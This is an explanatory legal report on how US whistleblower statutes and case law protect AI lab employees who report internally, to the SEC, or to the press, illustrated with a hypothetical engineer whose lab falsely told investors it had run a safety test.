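# How going public or reporting internally affects an AI lab insider's whistleblower status and a government investigation

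## What whistleblower status means and who can receive a report

Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing from inside an organisation to someone who can act on it. In the AI industry, the people best placed to do this are lab insiders, meaning current or former employees and contractors of companies that develop advanced AI. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that employees often witness wrongdoing well before the government or the public learns of it.

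American law has no single "whistleblower" status that a person gains by speaking up. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of federal and state statutes, court-made doctrines and company policies, in which private-sector employees have no federal protection by default. Congress has protected particular groups, such as railroad workers who report safety violations, and everyone else is protected only if some other law covers their situation.

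"Whistleblower status" is shorthand for four separate benefits: protection from retaliation, eligibility for a reward, protection from lawsuits for disclosing secrets, and confidentiality of the whistleblower's identity.

### The SEC and three federal statutes

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the US agency that enforces the laws on selling and trading shares and other investments. It investigates suspected fraud, sues companies and executives, and pays rewards for some tips. It has no power over conduct outside those laws, even if it is dangerous.

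The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's reward programme. It also lets a person who has reported to the SEC sue an employer that retaliates, and the remedies include reinstatement and double back pay.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids publicly traded companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. It offers no reward, but an employee who wins a retaliation case gets the job back, back pay with interest, and legal costs, according to *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, a page from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency.

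Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly cheats the federal government out of money is liable for triple damages and penalties. A private person can file a case on the government's behalf, called a qui tam suit, and typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

### The four benefits

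Retaliation is dismissal or other harm that an employer inflicts because of a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report that a particular law covers because of its subject, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. The law does not stop a company from firing someone who makes such a report, but it lets that person claim money or reinstatement afterwards.

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in a case, but only where the sanctions exceed $1 million, so a true and useful tip can still earn nothing. Bullock and Arnold put total SEC awards since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion, paid to more than 444 people. Awards have since slowed, to only $60 million in fiscal year 2025, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026).

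Whistleblowers need protection from suits for disclosing secrets because technology companies commonly require staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, and trade secret law applies even without a contract. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) explains a separate SEC rule that bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. Neither provision protects someone who gives the same material to a newspaper.

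SEC officials may not release information that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity until they must disclose it to a defendant in a public proceeding, though they may share it with prosecutors and other regulators. A person can submit a tip anonymously, but the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) states that an anonymous whistleblower who wants a reward must act through a lawyer. A manager may still guess who made the report if, for example, only four people knew the fact in question.

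An insider can have protection from retaliation without qualifying for a reward or statutory confidentiality. For example, an employee might write the SEC a letter describing a fraud, never file Form TCR (the agency's form for a tip, complaint or referral), and be fired when the employer finds out about the letter. Under SEC Rule 21F-2, which FindLaw reproduces, the letter can support a retaliation claim if the employee reasonably believed that it concerned a possible securities violation, because that protection does not depend on the reward procedures. But the employee cannot collect a reward or receive statutory confidentiality, because both require filing in the prescribed way. The SEC's *Whistleblower Awards and Protections* advises people who want that confidentiality to opt into the whistleblower programme even if they have no interest in money.

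Some of the confusion about whistleblower status comes from differing definitions of the word. The SEC staff's FAQ defines a whistleblower as a person who "voluntarily" provides "original information", but those are conditions for a reward. Rule 21F-2 defines the term more broadly, to include any individual who gives the SEC written information about a possible violation.

### Five possible recipients

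A lab insider can take a concern to five kinds of recipient:

- the company, through a manager, the board, a compliance office or a hotline (an internal report);
- a regulator, a term that here includes prosecutors, attorneys general and legislatures (a regulator report);
- an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests a lab's models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards;
- a journalist;
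- the public directly, for instance through a blog post or an open letter.

Giving information to a journalist and publishing it oneself both count as public disclosure.

Outside evaluators are the least familiar of the five, and their independence varies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes contractors hired by the developer from third parties with no commercial tie to it. An evaluator may have the expertise to understand a complaint that a regulator would struggle with, but a report to an evaluator does not count as a report to a government agency.

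Bommasani and colleagues break whistleblower laws down by the people they cover, the topics that qualify and the channel the person must use. The American laws most relevant to a lab insider differ on all three:

| Law and benefit | Who | What about | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act: retaliation protection | Employees who qualify as SEC whistleblowers | Possible violations of federal securities law | The SEC, in writing |
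| Sarbanes-Oxley Act: retaliation protection | Employees of publicly traded companies and of subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts | Mail, wire, bank, securities or shareholder fraud, or breach of an SEC rule | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| False Claims Act: reward | A private person who files suit | Knowingly false claims on federal money | A federal court and the Justice Department |
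| Defend Trade Secrets Act: shield against suits | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence |
| California Labor Code § 1102.5: retaliation protection | Employees in California | A violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation | A government agency, or internally |

Dodd-Frank protects an employee only if the written report reaches the SEC before the retaliation happens. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee has 180 days to file a complaint after the retaliation or after learning of it. The table does not list journalists, the public or outside evaluators as recipients, but European and British law protect some public disclosures under their own conditions.

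### The engineer's case

Suppose an engineer at a privately held AI lab works with the team responsible for its safety tests. The lab is raising money, and its presentation to investors describes a safety test of its newest model. The engineer discovers that nobody ran the test.

Much of securities law does not apply to the lab because its shares are not listed on a stock exchange. Private companies are exempt from most of the reporting duties that public ones have, and Sarbanes-Oxley would not normally cover the engineer unless the lab belonged to a publicly traded group. But the ban on fraud still applies to sales of the lab's shares. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule, forbids false or misleading statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities, and *Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2021) confirms that it covers the stock of both public and private companies.

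The best-known example is Theranos, the private blood-testing company that the SEC sued for fraud in 2018. Whistleblower Partners, the law firm representing Theranos whistleblower Tyler Shultz, quotes the SEC's then co-director of enforcement as saying "there is no exemption from the antifraud provisions" for a company merely because it is non-public. However, Pollman finds that private markets receive relatively light fraud scrutiny, and Winship argues in *Private Company Fraud* that the decline of public companies has deprived regulators of information they need to detect fraud. A tip from inside a private lab is therefore more valuable to the SEC than the same tip about a company that already publishes detailed accounts.

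In February 2026 the SEC sued a Texas software startup over an alleged lie like the one in the engineer's situation, about a test that did not happen as described. The startup had raised more than $4.2 million from at least 48 investors. According to the SEC's *C-Hear, Inc.; Adena Harmon* (2026), it falsely told them that third parties were trying out its main product and that the federal government had tried and failed to hack another product.

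The SEC has also brought cases over alleged misstatements about AI startups. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) describes charges against the founder of Nate, a private company that raised over $42 million for a shopping app. The founder allegedly said the app used AI to complete purchases, when contract workers were entering many of the orders by hand. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (August 2026) announced a settled case over an AI startup's alleged misstatements about revenue, valuation and customer demand.

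None of these companies developed frontier models, and none of the cases depended on a test for catastrophic risk. The engineer's lab could argue that the missing test was not important to investors' decision because they cared about revenue and performance. The engineer could reply that the lab chose to put the test in its presentation. Courts have had little chance to decide such disputes about AI. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of this enforcement by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, identifies the Nate case as the first of its kind heading for trial instead of settlement. The engineer does not have to win that argument before reporting. Protection from retaliation requires only a reasonable belief that the information relates to a possible violation.

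On these facts, the engineer could gain all four benefits by reporting to the SEC in writing, if the other conditions are met. If the engineer complained only inside the lab, Dodd-Frank's retaliation protection would not apply, because the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it requires a report to the SEC. California's statute might still apply. The False Claims Act would apply only if the lab had also used the false claim to obtain federal money, for example by selling the model to a government agency.

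### Conduct that is dangerous but lawful

If the lab had instead run the test, told its investors that the model did badly, and released it anyway, the danger to the public might be greater than in the first example. But there would be no securities case, because the lab would not have lied to its investors.

Many general whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that, with a little effort to get round its safeguards, provides extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. California's § 1102.5 would not protect an employee who warned the government about the model's release unless the release broke a law or regulation. Bommasani and colleagues note that even releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be legal. Bullock and Arnold consider illegality highly uncertain even when a company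 hides dangerous cyberattack abilities and misrepresents its test results in public statements. The engineer has a stronger claim to protection than the employee in the bioweapon example because the engineer's lab made its false statement to people who were buying its shares.

This shapes how insiders frame their complaints. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued in a California court, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that the suit cites unlawful conduct as well as danger. Kim claims to have warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, wording that suits a state law about legal violations.

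Not every law has this gap. Illinois protects employees who disclose, in good faith, a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and federal employees have a similar protection. Newer statutes written for AI companies narrow the gap further. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let competitors obtain secrets by hiring the people who know them, and could spread details of dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them.

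AI workers brought the problem to wide attention in 2024. That May, news reports revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements not to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. On June 4, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME counted thirteen signatories, eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind; six signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

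The signatories addressed their demands to the companies, so if the companies had agreed to all of them, employees would have gained corporate commitments but no new statutory rights. They asked for an end to agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. In return, they accepted that any report should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to go to the public.

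## Reporting only inside the company

An American employee who reports internally first, as the open letter's signatories were willing to do, takes a legal risk. An employee who has told only the company has no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank. They may have one under Sarbanes-Oxley if the company is publicly traded, or under California law if they work in California and their complaint is about lawbreaking.

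### Digital Realty v. Somers

Digital Realty, a publicly traded company that owns data centres, fired vice president Paul Somers after he reported possible securities violations to senior management, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. He had not told the SEC. He sued under Dodd-Frank rather than Sarbanes-Oxley. Dodd-Frank lets an employee go straight to federal court and allows more time to file. Jackson & Campbell's *Court Reads Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Law Narrowly, Excludes Internal Whistleblower* explains that Sarbanes-Oxley would have required him to complain to a government agency first.

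The case depended on two passages in Dodd-Frank. One defines a whistleblower as a person who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission" (the SEC). The other forbids employers to punish a whistleblower for several kinds of act, including any disclosure that Sarbanes-Oxley requires or protects. Somers argued that Dodd-Frank must protect internal reports because Sarbanes-Oxley protects them. A federal appeals court agreed, partly because it thought reading the definition literally would narrow the protection "to the point of absurdity".

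The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains why. Courts must follow a statute's explicit definition of a word, and this definition suited the law's purpose of getting people to tell the SEC what they knew. The Court also rejected the charge that this reading was absurd, because the reference to Sarbanes-Oxley still protects someone who reports to both the company and the SEC if the company then punishes them for the internal report. That situation may be common, because about 80% of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had reported internally first.

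Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, accepted that this reading "undoubtedly shields fewer individuals from retaliation than the alternative" (Insurance Journal, *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections*, 2018). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had argued for the narrow reading because it would spare companies expensive lawsuits. But the ruling gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before the company has had a chance to fix anything, because an employee who reports only internally has no Dodd-Frank protection while waiting for an answer.

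The SEC amended Rule 21F-2 in September 2020 to match the decision and to require that the report be in writing, so a telephone call to the agency is not enough. According to National Law Review, Dodd-Frank also protects an earlier complaint to a supervisor if it concerns the same subject as the SEC submission and the submission reaches the agency before the employer retaliates.

The employee does not have to tell the company about the tip. The SEC has charged companies that required staff to notify them or get their approval before contacting the agency.

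### Sarbanes-Oxley and stock market listings

Sarbanes-Oxley protects an internal report even if the SEC never learns of it. Protected recipients include supervisors, compliance staff, audit committees and directors, according to the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2020). But the law normally doesn't cover the staff of a privately held lab.

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's private contractors as well as the company's own staff. Two former employees of private firms that advised and managed Fidelity's mutual funds had alleged retaliation. The funds were subject to public reporting rules but had no employees, so a law that protected only the funds' own staff would have protected nobody. Oswald points out in *Somers Retreads the Logic of Lawson* that Ginsburg wrote the opinions in both *Lawson* and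 *Somers* and relied on the literal text each time, with opposite results for whistleblowers.

Many private AI labs sell services to listed companies, but *Lawson* may not protect their staff, because the Court did not settle how far the protection for contractors' staff extends. The engineer whose lab lied about a safety test is complaining about a fraud on the lab's own investors, which has little to do with any customer's shareholders. That is a much weaker claim than one from people who ran a public fund's business and complained about how it was run.

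A stock market listing removes the difficulty, and several labs are now listed, directly or through a parent company. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been public for years.

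OpenAI is still private. In June it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of the filing required before selling shares to the public, but chief executive Sam Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that the finance chief told staff to expect a listing in 2027. The draft does not by itself bring OpenAI's employees under Sarbanes-Oxley. For now, an Anthropic employee who tells a supervisor about suspected shareholder fraud has a federal protection that an OpenAI employee making the same complaint normally lacks.

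Even after a company lists, Sarbanes-Oxley covers only fraud and breaches of SEC rules, so it still doesn't protect every safety complaint. But a public company has to tell investors much more about itself, which gives it more opportunities to mislead them. How easily an employee could show that a statement was false depends on its wording. When Anthropic listed, chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its AI systems are safe, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). It would be hard to show that such a broad promise was false when he made it, but easier to check a statement to shareholders that a particular test took place.

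### California's protection for internal reports

Bullock and Arnold call California's whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies. It applies whether or not the employer has listed its shares. CSU Dominguez Hills' workplace notice, *Whistleblower Protection Act*, confirms that the statute covers people who work for private as well as public employers.

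Under the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee for giving information to any of these recipients:

- a government or law enforcement agency;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation;
- a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

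Talking to a teammate who lacks that authority does not qualify, and neither does posting on a company message board, unless the post reaches someone who has that authority.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. An employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected. The engineer's complaint fits this test because Rule 10b-5, the ban on misleading investors, is a federal regulation. A newer California statute, SB 53, covers some dangers even when no law has been broken.

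The statute applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job, so a lab cannot defend itself by arguing that a safety tester who reported a missing test was only doing routine work. It also applies when an employer retaliates because it believes an employee "may disclose" something, so a lab that dismissed the engineer to prevent a call to the SEC could be liable even if the engineer had not yet called.

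An employee who wins can recover legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, along with other remedies. But the statute protects employees, so independent contractors are in a weaker position. It also does not stop employers from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

Devin Kim's California lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX is a real case of this type. Kim lost his job in September 2025, before SpaceX bought xAI or listed its own shares. NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* reports his claim that a supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he also alleges that Ba misrepresented figures about a model to avoid an audit that European Union rules required.

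The allegation about European law may be the most specific claim of lawbreaking in those reports, but it fits section 1102.5 poorly because the section lists only local, state and federal law. The company could answer Kim's broader warning about unlawful acts by saying that he was predicting violations rather than disclosing one. The engineer's complaint is simpler because it concerns a false statement that the lab has already made to investors.

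Employees elsewhere depend on their own state's law. Debevoise says section 740 of New York's Labor Law may also support a claim by someone who loses their job after complaining about weak AI safeguards.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Company policies often cover more subjects than these statutes. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. It issued a much longer version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), in January 2026. In that version, OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff or contractors who report misconduct or an "AI safety concern" in good faith. Safety concerns include weak safeguards, gaps in testing and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks from its models. An employee could use the policy to object to a release that was dangerous but lawful.

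OpenAI staff can report to a manager, to the compliance, legal or human resources teams, or through an anonymous hotline. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, compliance staff and technical experts instead consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and they may refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline for finishing it.

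The policy also states that staff may report to outside authorities, including the SEC and Congress, without notifying the company. It treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on managing risks from more capable models. Reports go to the executive responsible for the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. When AIWI wrote, Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct. As of January 2026, xAI, Google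 DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies at all.

Under a policy like OpenAI's, the engineer could report both problems through a published process, because the false statement to investors counts as misconduct and the missing test counts as a safety concern. Under a policy like Anthropic's, the missing test would qualify only if the company's own safety commitments required that test, and the false statement would fall under rules that are not public.

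Neither policy is a substitute for a statute. Most American employment is "at will", meaning that the employer can end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company, but finds no binding language that would make the company's promise not to retaliate enforceable beyond what statutes already require. It also finds no process for appealing the outcome of a report. An employee whom OpenAI dismissed for raising concerns about a lawful but dangerous release might show that the company broke its promise and still have no legal claim.

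### The case for telling the company first

An internal report can fix a problem much faster than a government investigation. If the engineer's manager takes the false claim out of the presentation that afternoon, the next investor will not rely on it. The manager may also know something the engineer does not, such as that another team ran the test under a different name. OpenAI similarly argues for discussing safety concerns through normal channels because judging them takes a lot of context. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, says in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that well-structured internal systems reduce misconduct and catch risks early.

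An internal report can also lead the company to turn itself in. Debevoise describes a Justice Department programme under which a company that reports its own wrongdoing within 120 days of an internal complaint, and meets the other conditions, can earn a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it. But the programme rewards individuals only for information the department does not already have, so an employee who waits while the company prepares its own report may lose the reward.

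The main objection to reporting only inside the company is that it alerts the people who may be responsible. According to the SEC, an employee of a technology company raised concerns that it was overstating its number of paying customers. A co-founder cut off the employee's access to company systems, and someone used passwords saved on the employee's work laptop to get into his personal email and other accounts. The SEC brought a case against the co-founder for impeding a report to the agency, and later accused the chief executive of firing the employee in retaliation. Only the SEC can enforce the rule against impeding reports, so employees cannot sue under it.

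The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by the company's lawyers. Those lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass the complaint to the government.

Retaliation statistics support some caution about reporting internally. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. But most whistleblowers start internally, including 75% of those behind successful SEC cases in 2021. If both figures described the same group, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest. The groups differ, so that ratio is only a rough indication. Some difference is expected anyway, because a company is unlikely to punish someone for a report it does not know about.

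AIWI suggests that employees ask whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the problem, and whether fixing it would suit the company's commercial interests. The engineer has reason to doubt that an internal report would work, because someone senior probably approved the presentation and the false claim is helping the lab raise money. Also writing to the SEC on the same day would keep most of the speed of an internal report and add Dodd-Frank's protection.

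### The engineer reports on Monday and loses the job on Tuesday

Suppose the engineer, an employee in California, tells a manager on Monday that nobody ran the safety test described to investors. On Tuesday, the lab fires the engineer because of the complaint. The table shows whether the engineer has a retaliation claim, and how the answer would change if the lab were publicly traded or if the engineer had also written to the SEC on Monday.

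| Law | Private lab, manager only | Publicly traded lab, manager only | Private lab, manager and written SEC tip on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | No | No | Yes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Normally no | Yes | Normally no |
| California § 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False Claims Act | Only if the complaint concerned fraud on federal funds | Same | Same |

The False Claims Act is in the table because it also protects employees, contractors and agents who try to stop fraud against the government, and an internal complaint can count as such an effort.

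Even if the law covers the complaint, the engineer would still have to connect the dismissal to it. The timing is strong evidence, but the lab might produce records showing it decided weeks earlier to cut the job. The engineer would also need to show what the manager heard on Monday. A written message saying that the lab told investors it had run a test that never took place would be much better evidence than a conversation about "problems with the evals".

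If the engineer first writes to the SEC on Wednesday, the tip comes too late to support a Dodd-Frank claim over Tuesday's dismissal, though it could still qualify for a reward. If the engineer worked in a state with no comparable law, and the lab were private and took no federal money, the engineer might have no whistleblower claim over the dismissal.

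## Speaking to the press or the public

If the engineer had called a newspaper instead of a manager on Monday, neither California's § 1102.5 nor Dodd-Frank would have covered the call. The constitutional right to free speech would not have protected the engineer from the lab either, because it limits what the government can do to a speaker, not what a private company can do.

An insider who has already made a protected report does not lose that protection by going to the press afterwards. But the press disclosure can give the employer a separate, lawful reason for dismissal, and the employer may be able to persuade a court that it acted for that reason.

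### Tides v. Boeing

The leading American decision on corporate leaks to the press concerns two Boeing auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann. They joined a group of about ten employees who tested the computer controls behind Boeing's financial reporting. Sarbanes-Oxley required the company to assess those controls every year.

In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, Judge Silverman (2011) recounts that both men began complaining to management in February 2007. They said that managers pressed auditors to rate the controls as effective, and that outside contractors were helping to design the controls they audited. They also believed that unauthorised users could alter the audit ratings in Boeing's software.

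That April a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* left messages for both men. Neither answered at first, because they hoped to settle the matter inside the company. Neumann agreed to talk in late May, when the reporter came to his home with a colleague. Tides contacted her in July, after a poor performance review he considered unfounded, and forwarded her internal emails and documents from his work computer. The newspaper published its article on July 17. Boeing already suspected leaks and had investigators monitor both men's computers and email. It fired them about ten weeks after the article for releasing company information without permission.

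Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees who give information to federal agencies, Congress, or supervisors or colleagues with power to investigate. It does not list newspapers, but it also covers an employee who causes information "to be provided" to one of the listed recipients. Tides and Neumann argued that speaking to the press does this, because members of Congress and regulators may read the story and act.

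The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in May 2011. Silverman reasoned that if information qualified just because it might eventually reach an official, telling almost anyone would qualify and the list of recipients would have no purpose. Congress could have added the media to the list, or protected "any disclosure" as it had for federal employees. The court also cited a Senate committee report on the bill, which described employees reporting fraud to officials who could remedy it or to suitable people inside the company.

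The decision binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The National Whistleblowers Center had filed a brief supporting the two auditors, and its director at the time, Stephen Kohn, criticized the ruling. Whistleblowers Blog (2011) quotes his complaint that insiders could discuss fraud among themselves but lose their jobs if they tried to alert investors or the news media. The blog also faults the court for ignoring its own earlier decisions under employment discrimination laws, including one that protected a press conference. These discrimination cases are a weaker comparison than the blog suggests, because the main federal discrimination statute protects employees who "oppose" discrimination without specifying whom they must tell.

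The ruling leaves open one way that Sarbanes-Oxley might protect a disclosure to the media, although the same blog post describes the ruling as excluding all such protection. A second part of the statute protects employees who file, testify in or assist a legal proceeding about suspected fraud. The court declined to decide whether that part could cover a press disclosure because the auditors had not relied on it. An employee who tried this argument would have to explain how talking to a reporter assisted a proceeding, which would be difficult if nobody had filed one or was about to.

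### Why a federal air marshal won

Robert MacLean was an armed marshal who guarded passenger flights for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). He also leaked to a reporter and lost his job, but the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *DHS v. MacLean* (2015).

In July 2003 the TSA briefed its air marshals on a possible hijacking plot. A few days later it cancelled every overnight mission from Las Vegas until early August. MacLean, one of the marshals, thought this was dangerous and illegal. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an agent in the inspector general's office told him that nothing could be done. He then told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. Members of Congress criticised them, and within 24 hours of the story the TSA put the marshals back on the flights. It fired MacLean in 2006, after he admitted during another investigation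 that he had been the source.

The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, interprets a statute that protects federal employees for "any disclosure" they reasonably believe reveals lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The statute does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" or disclosures of information that an executive order keeps secret for national defence or foreign affairs.

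The TSA's regulations prohibited what MacLean had done, so the government argued that the first exception applied. The Court disagreed because Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same sentence, so "law" on its own did not include regulations. The Court also reasoned that if "law" did include them, an agency could escape the statute by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The government warned that air security would then depend on the personal judgment of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees. The Court called such concerns legitimate but left them to Congress and the president.

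The decision in MacLean's case rested on the wording of his statute, not on his having tried two internal channels first. A federal regulation was not enough to justify firing him, even though a company's media policy was enough to justify firing the Boeing auditors. By the same reasoning, a government scientist who tests AI models could have protection for telling a reporter about an unclassified danger that no statute requires the scientist to keep secret. An engineer at the lab that built the model would not have that protection, even if the engineer found the same danger with the same test.

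### The contributing factor test

Tides and Neumann had complained to managers for months before they spoke to the newspaper, and Sarbanes-Oxley can protect such complaints. The Ninth Circuit decided the case on the press disclosures alone. It did not decide whether the earlier complaints had contributed to the dismissals, or consider whether Boeing's stated reason was a pretext. *Tides* therefore does not establish that a leak removes protection for an earlier report.

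An employee who sues under Sarbanes-Oxley must show four things:

1. The employee made a protected report.
2. The employer knew or suspected it.
3. The employer then took action against the employee.
4. The report was a "contributing factor" in that action.

The employer then has a defence if it can prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. This is a higher standard than "more likely than not".

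In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much an employee must show about the employer's motives. Trevor Murray was a research strategist at UBS, a securities firm, and had to certify that his reports to customers were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong performance review, recommended removing him from the job, and UBS fired him.

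A jury found for Murray, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required him to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. It held that an employee must prove that the employer treated them worse because of the report, but not that the employer felt hostility. UBS had objected that this would make employers liable for innocent decisions. The Court answered that the same-action defence deals with that problem, since a court should ask what the employer would have done to an otherwise identical employee who had made no report.

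The case then went back to the appeals court, which threw out the $903,300 verdict a second time. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges found this too broad, because the report must cause or help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before firing a whistleblower. The report affected how the company handled the dismissal, but it may not have contributed to the decision.

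Murray asked the Supreme Court to review his case again. In his petition, *Murray v UBS Securities* (2025), he counted eight appeals courts that had adopted the broader definition. On November 24, 2025, the Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The meaning of "contributing factor" therefore still depends partly on where an employee sues, and a Sarbanes-Oxley claim is harder to bring in New York than in most places.

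California uses a similar two-stage test for claims under § 1102.5, with the same heavy burden on the employer. Dodd-Frank's text has no such rule, so an employee who relies on it may have to prove a stronger link between the SEC report and the dismissal.

### When a leak follows a report

Suppose the engineer, still an employee of a private lab in California, tells a manager and writes to the SEC on Monday. On Wednesday the engineer gives a newspaper the presentation that the lab showed investors. On Friday the lab fires the engineer and cites the leak.

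Both of Monday's reports are still protected, so the lab may not fire the engineer for making them. But it can argue that it would have fired anyone who gave that presentation to a newspaper. Its best evidence would be earlier cases where it fired leakers who had never complained about anything. A written rule against leaks to the media, like OpenAI's, would also help.

The engineer would look for signs that the lab applied its rule selectively. Perhaps it had overlooked an earlier leak that made a product look impressive, or had begun searching the engineer's email on Tuesday, before the leak. A message from an executive complaining about the SEC report would be stronger evidence. To win, the lab would have to show that it would have fired this engineer for the leak even without the SEC report, not merely that it was entitled to fire a leaker.

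The order of events can settle part of the dispute. If the lab demoted the engineer on Tuesday, it could not cite Wednesday's leak as the reason. Tides received his poor performance review before he contacted the reporter, so the contact could not have caused the review. The court did not decide whether his earlier complaints had caused it.

What the engineer says in public also affects the case. Announcing "I have reported this to the SEC" makes it hard for the lab to deny that it knew about the report, and the lab's knowledge is one of the four things an employee must show under Sarbanes-Oxley. The announcement also gives the lab less to complain about than handing over a confidential document would. But an employer can usually dismiss an at-will employee for public criticism, unless another law protects the criticism.

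| What the engineer did before the dismissal | Reports that California law or Dodd-Frank protects | The lab's likely argument |
|---|---|---|
| Told a manager and wrote to the SEC | Both | It had already decided to cut the job |
| Told a manager and wrote to the SEC, then leaked the presentation | Both, but not the leak | It would have fired anyone who leaked the presentation |
| Leaked the presentation, then wrote to the SEC | The SEC report | It was already going to fire the engineer for the leak |
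| Only leaked the presentation | None | These laws do not apply |

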